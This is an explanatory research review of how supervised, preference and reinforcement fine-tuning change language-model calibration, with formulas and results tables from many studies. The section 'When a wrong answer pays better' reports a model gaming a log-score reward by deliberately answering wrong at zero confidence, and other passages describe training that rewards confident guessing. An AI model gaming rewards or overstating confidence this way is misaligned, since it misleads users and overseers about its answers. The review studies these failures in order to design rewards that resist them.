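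The study concludes from this near-even split that nobody can predict the direction from the model before tuning. But the split is probably misleading, because some of the 12 scores, such as entropy, go up when the model is less confident, and the study did not reverse their sign. When Llama 3.1 8B learned GSM8K, the ratio fell by 0.257 for average token probability and rose by 0.259 for average token entropy. Both changes reflect the same deterioration, but the study counts them as opposite directions.

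After fine-tuning, average token probability alone ranked outputs better in all six models on SQuAD and in five of the six on translation, but worse in four of the six on GSM8K. The two models whose rankings improved on GSM8K, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 14B, were the largest. The effect of fine-tuning therefore seems to depend a good deal on the task and perhaps on the size of the model.

The untuned models are also an awkward baseline because some were not yet attempting the task, so the study also compares the end of the first pass with the end of training. The ratio fell in 110 of the 216 combinations, but only two of these decreases were significant, which suggests that most of the change happened during the first pass.

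#### From one pass to the next

The researchers also trained each model for ten passes and measured the ratio after each one. It fell by as much as 0.290 in a single pass. Which score performed best sometimes changed as well. For Qwen2.5 14B on translation, a score based on the ratio between the likeliest and less likely outputs did well in the early passes, but one based on the sum of their probabilities did better later.

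For every combination of model and task, average token probability rose from one pass to the next for 51% to 68% of test outputs. On SQuAD and GSM8K, most of these increases came without a better answer. Between the first pass and the end of training, 51% of Llama 3.1 8B's changes on SQuAD combined higher confidence with a worse answer, and 12% combined lower confidence with a better one. With scores based on the variation between answers, the opposite error was more common, with confidence falling as quality rose.

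Outputs that resembled the training data also tended to get higher confidence on some tasks, though the association was small. *Confident in a Confidence Score* gives this as a reason why token probability can rise without the answers improving. The finding fits the account of memorization above.

### When fine-tuning makes a model less confident

Training on single answers does not always sharpen a model's probabilities. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Haj Ahmed, Zhang and Grissom, 2026) trained seven models to answer multiple-choice questions about short passages in Arabic. The target was always one digit from 1 to 4, and training made three passes over 4,800 questions. The study then tested the models on 100 questions in each of six other languages.

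The entropy of the four answer probabilities measures the model's uncertainty, from 0 bits when it is certain to 2 bits when all four options are equally likely. GPT-OSS-120B became more certain, with entropy falling by an average of 0.34 bits, while its accuracy rose from 45.3% to 78.8%. Qwen3-4B-Instruct became less certain, with entropy rising in every language, by an average of 0.42 bits. Its accuracy rose only from 72.8% to 74.2%, and its probability for the correct answer hardly changed.

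Haj Ahmed and colleagues describe this as interference with a model that was already well calibrated. They did not measure calibration error, though, and their own figures imply that the model was overconfident on Amharic before tuning. Its entropy there rose by 1.05 bits and cannot exceed 2 bits, so it averaged at most 0.95 bits before tuning. The highest probability in a distribution is at least 2^(−H), where H is the entropy in bits, so the model's average confidence was at least 52%. It got only 37% of the Amharic questions right, so it had been overconfident by at least 15 percentage points, and some loss of confidence was an improvement.

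A likely explanation is that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had become overconfident during its earlier chat training, and cross-entropy penalized its confident mistakes on new questions. Results from two versions of Qwen3-8B support this. When both were trained on the same Arabic questions with the same settings, the base model's entropy fell by 0.19 bits, while the chat version's rose by 0.12 bits. The effect of supervised fine-tuning on confidence seems to depend on the model's initial confidence.

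### Logistic and squared losses on preferences

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the one that a person preferred. Direct preference optimization (DPO) and its alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), apply the two losses of this report's comparison to such pairs. Both use the change in log odds between the preferred and the rejected answer, relative to the starting model:

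h = ln[π(preferred)/π(rejected)] − ln[π₀(preferred)/π₀(rejected)].

π is the probability the model assigns to an answer, and π₀ is the probability the starting model assigned to it. DPO minimizes −ln σ(βh), where σ is the logistic function and β is a constant the engineer chooses. This is the logistic loss of the one-weight model, with βh in place of the weight. IPO, which Azar and colleagues proposed, minimizes the squared error (h − 1/(2τ))², where τ is also a constant.

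Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, and let h now measure the shift toward A. DPO's expected loss is lowest when σ(βh) = p, which gives h = ln(p/(1 − p))/β. Under IPO, the target for h is 1/(2τ) for a share p of the labels and −1/(2τ) for the rest, so the best value is the average, (2p − 1)/(2τ). The table uses β = τ = 0.1. Its last two columns give A's share of the two answers' combined probability, assuming the starting model assigned both the same probability.

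| People who prefer A | h, DPO | h, IPO | A's share, DPO | A's share, IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 4.05 | 1 | 98.3% | 73.1% |
| 80% | 13.86 | 3 | 99.9999% | 95.3% |
| 95% | 29.44 | 4.5 | over 99.9999% | 98.9% |
| 100% | infinite | 5 | 100% | 99.3% |

Apart from a constant factor, these are the best outputs under logistic loss and squared error from the theory of calibrated probabilities. If each pair has only one label and the model can fit all the labels, every preference looks unanimous. Much as with separable data, the DPO loss then has no minimum at any finite h, so h keeps growing until training stops, while under IPO h stops at 5.

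*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) discusses preference collapse, in which a model favors an answer more strongly than people do. The table shows that this can happen without memorized labels. In its example, 80% of people prefer A, but a perfectly trained DPO model gives A odds of about a million to one. σ(βh) is still exactly 0.8, so DPO is a proper loss for forecasting what people prefer. But the model generates its answers from the probabilities π, and if it gave both answers equal probability before training, π matches the forecast only when β = 1. As with squared error and softmax, the mismatch comes from how the probabilities are read out.

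IPO limits the shift but still exaggerates the preference, since 95.3% is well above 80%. A larger τ would make the shift smaller. With τ = 1 and equal starting probabilities, A would reach only 62% even if it were always preferred.

#### A preference is not a probability of being right

Neither loss measures whether an answer is true. If 80% of people prefer the shorter of two correct explanations, that does not mean the shorter one is 80% likely to be right. If most people prefer a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy right one, both losses make the wrong answer more probable. A model could predict human preferences perfectly and still be badly calibrated about facts, and IPO's finite target does not rule this out.

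The usual calibration tests measure the probability a model assigns to a letter in a multiple-choice exam, while preference training mostly compares longer answers. Xiao and colleagues argue that the tendency to concentrate probability on one response carries over to these exams, so the model puts most of its probability on one letter whether or not it is correct. Their measurements fit this explanation, but the study did not vary β or compare DPO with IPO, so other parts of the training could also be responsible.

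### Repairing preference-trained models

Xiao and colleagues studied four poorly calibrated open models: versions of Llama 3.1, Olmo 2 and Mistral trained with DPO, and Vicuna, which they list as trained with RLHF. On 2,000 exam questions, the models' ECE ranged from 0.142 to 0.201. For their main fix, they fine-tuned the models with ordinary cross-entropy on the correct answer letter, making five passes over 3,000 other questions from the same exams. This lowered ECE to between 0.024 and 0.065 and slightly raised accuracy in all four models. Adding a term that directly penalized calibration error made little difference.

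The repair also worked on science questions from a different exam, where the ECE fell from 0.085–0.133 to 0.023–0.069. On those questions, temperature scaling did about as well as the repair for Llama and slightly better for Vicuna, but much worse for Olmo and Mistral.

In a more ambitious version, the models also learned to predict the text of the questions. This training alone brought accuracy to about 90% but left calibration poor, so Xiao and colleagues added a penalty. The penalty groups the training questions by confidence and pulls the model's top probability on each question toward its group's accuracy. Accuracy on the original exams then rose by 17 to 23 percentage points, and ECE was between 0.047 and 0.099. On the science exam, accuracy rose by only 2 to 8 points, so much of the larger gain may be specific to the exams used in training.

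Xiao and colleagues explain the trade-off with a theory in which perfect calibration becomes impossible above a certain accuracy. Their theorems assume that a model can represent any probabilities, but such a model could always be perfectly calibrated by keeping its answers and reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence in every one, like the earlier example that always reports 0.7. If more accurate models are harder to calibrate in practice, the reason must lie in how they learn.

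#### A retest with the opposite result

*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) retested the cross-entropy repair on the same four models. Four of the five researchers had also worked on the original study. The table compares the ECE in the two studies when the training and test questions came from the same exams. CALM is the method that the 2026 study proposes.

| Model | Before repair, 2025 | Temperature scaling, 2025 | Cross-entropy repair, 2025 | Temperature scaling, 2026 | Cross-entropy repair, 2026 | CALM, 2026 |
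|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.022 | 0.241 | 0.175 |
| Vicuna | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.029 | 0.239 | 0.038 |
| Olmo 2 | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.059 | 0.237 | 0.086 |
| Mistral | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.056 | 0.245 | 0.253 |

The cross-entropy repair beat temperature scaling on every model in the 2025 study but was four to eleven times worse in the 2026 study. It raised accuracy by 1 to 4 percentage points in the first study and by 5 to 12 points in the second, so the training in the second study probably changed the models much more. A little cross-entropy training on new questions may correct confident mistakes, while a lot of it on the same 2,000 or 3,000 questions may create new overconfidence. This explanation remains a conjecture because the exams and training settings also differed somewhat.

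CALM tries to avoid the problem by rewarding uncertainty directly. It gives each token in the vocabulary its own multiplier and shift for the logits. Training adjusts the model's weights to minimize cross-entropy on the training questions, and adjusts the multipliers and shifts to raise the entropy of predictions on held-out questions. The entropy objective doesn't use the correct answers, so it can't determine when confidence matches accuracy. Jin and colleagues therefore tried several settings and chose those with the lowest ECE, as long as accuracy stayed above 80% of its original level.

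The main test used general instructions instead of exam questions as training data. CALM lowered the ECE of all four models. Mistral's ECE fell from 0.335 to 0.082, but its accuracy also fell, from 59.8% to 51.6%. A simple entropy penalty with a fixed weight gave Mistral a higher ECE (0.210) and lower accuracy (44.2%) than CALM did. The cross-entropy repair raised Vicuna's ECE from 0.058 to 0.175. Results for Llama and Mistral varied between runs, so their exact figures are less reliable.

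Temperature scaling was the best method for three of the four models when the temperature was chosen on questions from the same exams, but it transferred poorly. With a temperature chosen on other data, Llama's ECE rose from 0.178 to 0.251.

Jin and colleagues also tested open-ended questions, training on one trivia dataset and testing on another. They measured confidence by how often sampled answers agreed in meaning. CALM's average calibration error was 0.067, compared with 0.085 for the unrepaired models and 0.111 for the cross-entropy repair with its best settings. Label smoothing on Vicuna had an error of 1.0, which is possible only if the model's sampled answers to each question always agreed and were always wrong.

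## Experiments with rewards for correct answers only

Preference training needs people to compare answers, but in mathematics and programming a computer can check them instead. Developers train most reasoning models (models that write out their reasoning before answering) on such checks, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program compares the model's final answer with a reference and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The reward depends only on the final answer, not on the probability the model assigned to it or the confidence the model expressed, so it is not a proper scoring rule.

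### Why certainty earns the most reward

Suppose three answers to a certain kind of question look plausible, and the model can't tell which is right. The first is right on 50% of such questions, the second on 30% and the third on 20%. If the model gives them with probabilities a, b and c, its expected reward is

0.5a + 0.3b + 0.2c.

When three answers have chances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of being correct, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1, a model that samples the answers in proportion to their chances has an expected reward of 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. A model that always gives the first answer has an expected reward of 0.5. Expected reward is linear in the model's probabilities, so moving probability to the first answer always raises it, and it is highest when that answer has probability 1. Expected log loss, by contrast, is lowest when the model's probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

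Training therefore raises accuracy from 38% to 50%, but the model now always gives the first answer, which is right only half the time. The model has not learned anything new about these questions, since an engineer could have reached the same 50% before training by sampling many answers and taking the most common one.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents a proof that every best solution puts all its probability on a single response. This is slightly too strong, because if two responses are both right, any split between them earns the full reward. Certainty is harmful on questions where the model can't identify the right answer, including new questions that resemble the training set.

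Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at a question, often eight, and the training program subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If two of eight attempts are right, each right one scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, and training makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely. If all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Cross-entropy would strongly correct a model that gives the same wrong answer 99% of the time and the right one otherwise, but under GRPO all eight of that model's attempts are wrong 92% of the time, which leaves it uncorrected.

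### A penalty for leaving the starting model

Engineers often subtract a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting version. The usual choice is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(π/π₀) over the model's own answers, where π and π₀ are again an answer's current and starting probabilities. If r is an answer's expected reward, the best probabilities are proportional to

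π₀ × e^(r/β).

The table applies this to the three answers, starting from a calibrated model.

| Penalty β | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 38.0% |
| 1 | 0.559 | 0.275 | 0.166 | 39.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.908 | 0.074 | 0.018 | 48.0% |
| 0.01 | over 0.999999 | under 0.000001 | under 0.000001 | 50.0% |

The penalty limits overconfidence, but with any finite β, training still moves the model away from calibrated probabilities. The result also depends on the starting model. If that model had given the three answers probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, training with β = 0.1 would raise the first answer's probability to 0.75. A proper loss has its optimum at 0.5 for that answer, whatever the starting model.

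The formula has the same form as Bayes's rule, with the starting model as the prior and e^(r/β) as the strength of the evidence. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) argues that this update is principled if the reward is calibrated. A fixed reward of 1 multiplies the odds of the rewarded answer by e^(1/β), about 22,000 when β = 0.1, regardless of how strong the evidence is.

In practice the penalty may be tiny or absent. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) set β to 0.001, and *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) left the penalty out.

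### Why stated confidence drifts

A reward for correct answers only does not depend on stated confidence. If the model writes its confidence after the answer, a response ending in "20%" earns the same reward as an otherwise identical response ending in "99%". *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out that the objective therefore does not penalize confidence in wrong answers.

The average update to the confidence tokens is zero, but stated confidence can still change. The same weights produce the reasoning, the answer and the confidence, so training one affects the others. Individual updates are also noisy, because every token in a successful attempt becomes more likely, including whatever confidence the model happened to write.

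*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), a study of training with random rewards, suggests one way this noise might build up in a particular direction. Training programs usually limit how far an update can raise a token's probability. If the limit is 20% of the current probability, a token at 0.5 can gain 0.1, while a token at 0.01 can gain only 0.002. If a model already writes "95%" most of the time, such updates might make it do so even more often, but the link to stated confidence is a conjecture.

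### Calibration before and after training

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so that some uncertainty was unavoidable. They asked the model to state its confidence only during testing. In a second experiment, they trained the same base model on mathematics. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics, and Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on seven tasks. Each cell below gives the value before and after training with a correctness-only reward.

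| Study and test | Type of confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani, HotpotQA | stated | 39.7% → 63.0% | 0.53 → 0.37 | 0.54 → 0.50 |
| Damani, same model on six other tests | stated | 53.3% → 53.9% | 0.40 → 0.46 | 0.54 → 0.50 |
| Damani, mathematics | stated | 56.1% → 72.9% | 0.39 → 0.26 | 0.56 → 0.47 |
| Ma, mathematics | stated | 46.4% → 57.4% | 0.435 → 0.372 | 0.609 → 0.532 |
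| Ma, mathematics | answer probability | 49.0% → 60.4% | 0.311 → 0.248 | 0.796 → 0.749 |
| Xie, seven tasks | probability of a label or of "yes" | 78.2% → 80.6% | 0.163 → 0.135 | 0.806 → 0.809 |

ECE fell in five of the six rows, although all three studies describe this training as harmful to calibration. The one row where it rose covers the six tests unrelated to the training questions, where accuracy hardly changed. In the other rows, such as the one for *Humanity's Last Exam*, ECE probably fell mainly because accuracy rose. AUROC, which does not improve simply because accuracy rises, fell in every row except the last.

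After training on HotpotQA, the model appears to have given nearly 100% confidence on every question. Its measured ECE was 0.37 and its AUROC 0.50 at 63.0% accuracy, and its ECE was 0.46 at 53.9% accuracy. A model that always gives 100% confidence would have the same values at those accuracies.

The trained model's average probability for its answer tokens still partly separated correct answers from wrong ones on HotpotQA, with an AUROC of 0.72, but barely did so on mathematics, where the AUROC was 0.52. These probabilities were far too high, with an ECE of 0.36 on HotpotQA. Damani and colleagues explain that the model usually reaches an answer during its reasoning, so it assigns the answer's tokens probabilities near 1 when it writes them. Prompting the model to analyze its uncertainty before stating a confidence lowered the ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

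Ma and colleagues also report a measure that counts only the groups of predictions in which confidence exceeds accuracy. For answer probability, it rose from 0.312 to 0.362. By the formula they give, this measure can't be larger than ECE, which was 0.248 after training. They must have computed it differently, so the rise is weak evidence of growing overconfidence.

### The same data under three objectives

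Xie and colleagues held the training data fixed and changed the objective, which was not possible in the comparisons of released models. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct for 1,600 steps with supervised fine-tuning, GRPO or DPO, using 5,000 examples from each of seven benchmarks.

For classification tasks, they measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label divided by the total probability of all allowed labels. For mathematics and trivia, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was correct, and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The training data included such self-checks on both right and wrong answers.

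| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

The results on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, closely match the theory. If an answer has probability p of being right, then in a self-check "yes" earns an expected reward of p and "no" earns 1 − p. The best policy is therefore to always say "yes" when p is above 0.5 and always say "no" when it is below. Cross-entropy, by contrast, is lowest when the model's probability of "yes" equals p. Xie and colleagues sorted the answers into ten equal groups by confidence, and the table shows the third to seventh groups for each model.

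| Group | Accuracy, GRPO | Confidence, GRPO | Accuracy, supervised | Confidence, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.7% | 0.000 | 15.2% | 0.228 |
| 4 | 30.2% | 0.000 | 23.3% | 0.312 |
| 5 | 44.4% | 0.011 | 44.0% | 0.457 |
| 6 | 66.6% | 0.959 | 63.8% | 0.644 |
| 7 | 79.5% | 1.000 | 81.3% | 0.784 |

With GRPO, confidence jumps from almost 0 to almost 1 as accuracy passes 50%. In the starting model, the jump came between groups with 24% and 34% accuracy, so GRPO moved it to about where we would expect it from the reward. The reward produced extreme confidence in both directions. On TriviaQA, about three-fifths of the GRPO model's ECE came from confidence that was too low, although Xie and colleagues say that reinforcement learning causes overconfidence.

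Confidence scores close to 0 or 1 are of little use for decisions that depend on a threshold. Xie and colleagues had models look up documents whenever their confidence fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions for which the starting model looked up documents from 25% to only 31%. For the supervised model, the share rose from 2% to 84%, so an engineer could adjust the threshold to control how often the model looked up documents.

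This is good evidence that the objective matters, but it comes from one small model. Xie and colleagues report that the model had been through GRPO before the experiment, so the results are better evidence of how supervised training repairs a model than of how reinforcement learning first damages one. The supervised training also made fewer than two passes over the data and included labeled self-checks. Several passes over single answers can have the opposite effect, as in the failed retest of the cross-entropy repair.

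### Do accuracy and calibration conflict?

Ma and colleagues argue that reducing overconfidence conflicts with improving accuracy. They assume that a model tends to be more confident in its correct responses than in its wrong ones. Training that lowers average confidence then makes confident responses less likely, even though these are correct more often than average. They prove that, in an overconfident model, the gradient for calibration therefore points partly against the gradient for accuracy.

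The proof treats accuracy as fixed when it computes the calibration gradient, so it leaves out the way better accuracy can improve calibration. Suppose a model is 60% accurate and has an average confidence of 0.90, with 0.95 on right responses and 0.825 on wrong ones. Moving one percentage point of probability from wrong to right responses raises accuracy by 0.01 but average confidence by only 0.00125, which shrinks the gap between them from 0.300 to 0.291. The conflict arises only when training pushes confidence down without improving the answers. Damani and colleagues also prove that accuracy and calibration are compatible at the optimum of their own reward, which is based on the Brier score. A conflict between gradients could still make that optimum hard to reach.

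Ma and colleagues propose a method called DCPO to separate the two goals. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. The correctness reward affects only the tokens before the marker, and a second reward affects only the confidence after it. The second reward is minus the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target. The target combines the correctness of that attempt with the share of the model's eight attempts that were right.

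The absolute difference is not a proper score for single outcomes. If an answer is right 70% of the time and the target is whether that answer is correct, stating 100% gives an average error of 0.30, while stating 70% gives 0.42. If the target is the share of correct attempts, the best confidence is close to 70%. An equal mix of the two targets would make about 85% the best confidence.

DCPO nevertheless worked well on Qwen3-8B, with an accuracy of 60.8% and an ECE of 0.128 on the mathematics tests. Without the separation, accuracy was 57.3% and ECE was 0.258. DCPO's advantage over a Brier-based reward of the kind Damani and colleagues use was mostly in accuracy, as that reward had an accuracy of 56.5% and an ECE of 0.139.

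### Reward models that penalize doubt

Many requests to a chatbot have no answer that a program can check. For these, developers train a reward model to predict which responses people will prefer, then train the chatbot to score well on it. This reward does depend on stated confidence, but often in the wrong way.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), Leng, Huang and colleagues took pairs of identical responses and added a random high confidence score (7 to 10 out of 10) to one copy and a random low score (0 to 3) to the other. Reward models consistently preferred the copy with the high score, whether the response was good or bad. Chatbots trained against such reward models had higher ECE and lower AUROC than the same chatbots after supervised fine-tuning alone. Leng and colleagues then fine-tuned the reward model to prefer high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad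 ones. This lowered the Llama3-8B chatbot's ECE on school mathematics by 6.4 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.7.

The bias may be more against hedging than in favor of certainty. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Human annotators were also biased against hedging and slightly preferred plain statements to emphatic ones. The reward model had apparently learned this preference from people.

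Newer reward models have the same problem. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including the top model in a prominent ranking. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it followed "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". When only the right answer carried this hedge, the models' accuracy at picking it dropped by an average of 22.6%.

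Fein and colleagues found a direction in each model's internal activations that separated hedged from direct answers, and removed the component along it. The models then tended to prefer hedged answers on questions they got wrong and direct answers on questions they got right. Their average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%. The researchers did not train chatbots with the corrected rewards, so the effect on a chatbot's calibration is unknown.

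### When "I don't know" scores zero

Benchmarks that give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer encourage guessing. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out that rewarding only correct answers has the same effect in training. In their *Nature* article *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues prove that under such grading a guess never scores less on average than abstaining, and that some guess always scores more.

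Their remedy is an old one from human exams, a penalty for errors. If an answer is right with probability p and an error costs L points, answering earns p − L(1 − p) on average. This is above zero only when p exceeds L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence t, the grader should therefore set

L = t/(1 − t).

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 3. At p = 0.75, the expected score for answering is 0.75 − 3 × 0.25 = 0, the same as for abstaining. The table gives the expected score for answering at three levels of confidence.

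| Threshold t | Penalty | p = 0.6 | p = 0.8 | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini is more accurate, but if each wrong answer loses a point, it scores −56 points per hundred questions, against −5 for GPT-5-mini. When Kalai and colleagues told both models that only right answers would count, GPT-5-mini answered nearly everything and got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini, so it had evidently held back some right answers before.

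Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question itself. They tried this in February 2026 with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the models generally abstained more as the penalty rose. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores, so they would have scored higher by never answering. Stating the penalty evidently did not enable the models to recognize reliably when they were wrong.

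They also tested a simple safeguard, in which a model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, this lowered every model's accuracy, in Gemini 3 Pro's case from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it. Once the questions stated the grading rule, the safeguard raised every model's score at every penalty. (At a penalty of zero, it chose the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.)

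### Can calibration survive?

A model that always guesses need not be overconfident, since it could say it is only 20% sure of each answer and would receive the same correctness-only reward. The reward therefore better explains why training fails to correct stated overconfidence than where that overconfidence comes from. Kalai and colleagues reply that honest confidence does not solve the problem they care about. A model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has no calibration error, but it still gives people false answers, and some people will ignore the warning.

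*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) offers evidence that models can stay calibrated when trained with such rewards. It compares DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek built from V3 using reinforcement learning. R1 declined far fewer factual questions, and its stated confidence had a lower ECE on the questions that both models attempted. The ECE comparison excludes the questions that only R1 attempted, on which its accuracy was modest. R1's training also included supervised stages, so the reward may not have caused the improvement.

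Sources also disagree about how much of the problem comes from grading. In his talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala, a co-author of the *Nature* article, says that training after the base model stage destroys calibration by penalizing "I don't know" as much as an error. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* more cautiously says that evaluations encourage guessing but do not directly cause hallucinations. The experiments in *Nature* changed the prompts and the scoring but did not train a model with error penalties, so they can't settle the question. Kalai and colleagues also concede that real users rarely state a confidence threshold.

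A single threshold reveals little about confidence, since with a penalty of 3 a model should answer whether it is 76% or 99% sure. Using many thresholds reveals more. Suppose a right answer earns 1, an error earns 0 and abstaining earns t, which creates the same incentive as the penalty. If a model with confidence q answers whenever q is above t, its average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is

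½ × [1 + y − (q − y)²],

where y is 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The last term is the Brier score, so a reward averaged over every threshold favors both right answers and honest confidence.

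## Experiments with rewards for stated confidence

If we double the averaged reward at the end of the previous section and subtract 1, we get

y − (q − y)²,

where q is the stated confidence and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Damani and colleagues trained models with this reward and call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. Like a correctness-only reward, it pays 1 for a right answer, but it then subtracts the Brier score of the stated confidence. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81.

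If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected reward is

p² − (q − p)².

The expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence q equals p, the chance that its answer is correct. An honest report then earns p², so the reward favors both better answers and honest confidence. For the three answers with chances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in the previous section, honest reports earn 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, so the best policy is to always give the first answer and state a confidence of 50%. RLCR still pushes the probability of giving that answer toward 1, just as a correctness-only reward does, so only the stated confidence becomes calibrated.

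### Accuracy and calibration under RLCR

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the modified HotpotQA questions described earlier and, in a separate experiment, on 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. The table compares RLCR with a correctness-only reward on the same data.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy, correctness-only | Accuracy, RLCR | ECE, correctness-only | ECE, RLCR | AUROC, correctness-only | AUROC, RLCR |
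|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| HotpotQA | six other sets | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics | mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Mathematics | five other sets | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

RLCR lowered accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points and cut the ECE by about half or more. AUROC rose in every row, so the model had not simply learned to state lower confidence. The ECE on unfamiliar tasks was still high, at above 0.2.

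The RLCR models also write a short analysis of their uncertainty before stating their confidence. Without this analysis, the HotpotQA model's ECE was 0.09 instead of 0.03, and its responses were less than half as long. The correctness-only model's ECE was 0.37, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

Before the mathematics training, Damani and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the model on 500 uncertainty analyses written by DeepSeek-R1. This raised AUROC on mathematics from 0.67 to 0.78, but accuracy on the five other sets fell to 43.8%, below the base model's 47.8%. They suspect the fine-tuning erased some of the model's existing knowledge.

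An engineer could instead leave the answering model unchanged and train a second model to predict whether the first model's answers are right. Damani and colleagues did this once with cross-entropy and once with squared error. On familiar questions, the two losses gave almost the same calibration. On new tasks, cross-entropy gave the lower ECE after HotpotQA training (0.24 against 0.33), but squared error gave the lower ECE after mathematics training (0.27 against 0.33).

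### When a wrong answer pays better

The Brier score and the log score are both proper, but the log score can't safely replace the Brier score in this reward. If a right answer earns 1 + ln q and a wrong one earns ln(1 − q), the model can earn 0 by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating a confidence of zero. An honest attempt at a hard question earns less than 0 on average. Doubling the Brier term causes the same problem, because an honest attempt with probability p of being right then earns 2p² − p on average, which is negative when p is below 0.5.

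| Chance of being right | RLCR | Doubled Brier term | Plain log term | Log term × 0.19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.30 | 0.11 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | −0.08 | −0.27 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 | 0.47 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.71 |

The table gives the expected reward for an honest attempt. With the plain log term, a deliberately wrong answer is better whenever p is below about 0.65. The confidence term is still proper in every column, since it rewards honest confidence in whatever answer the model gives. But the model also chooses the answer, so it can give one that is certain to be wrong and accurately report zero confidence.

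Damani and colleagues demonstrated this with an artificial task. The model saw up to five random draws from five options with unknown probabilities, and had to predict the next draw. It could also answer −1, which was always wrong. With the plain log term, the model learned to answer −1 at zero confidence almost every time, so its accuracy was 0% and its calibration error was zero. With RLCR, it made real predictions, and its accuracy was 34.4% and its ECE was 0.02.

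### Conditions for a reward that cannot be gamed

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which rewards avoid this problem. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer with stated confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. They prove that three conditions are necessary and sufficient:

- c × (slope of f) + (1 − c) × (slope of g) = 0 at every confidence c.
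- As confidence rises, f never falls and g never rises.
- At the lowest confidence, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

The conditions on the slopes ensure that, for any given answer, reporting confidence honestly maximizes the expected reward. The condition at the lowest confidence makes it worthwhile to give the answer most likely to be right. When the model reports honestly, its expected reward changes at the rate f(p) − g(p) as its chance p of being right increases. Since f never falls and g never rises, this difference is smallest at the lowest confidence. If it is not negative there, a better chance of being right never lowers the expected reward.

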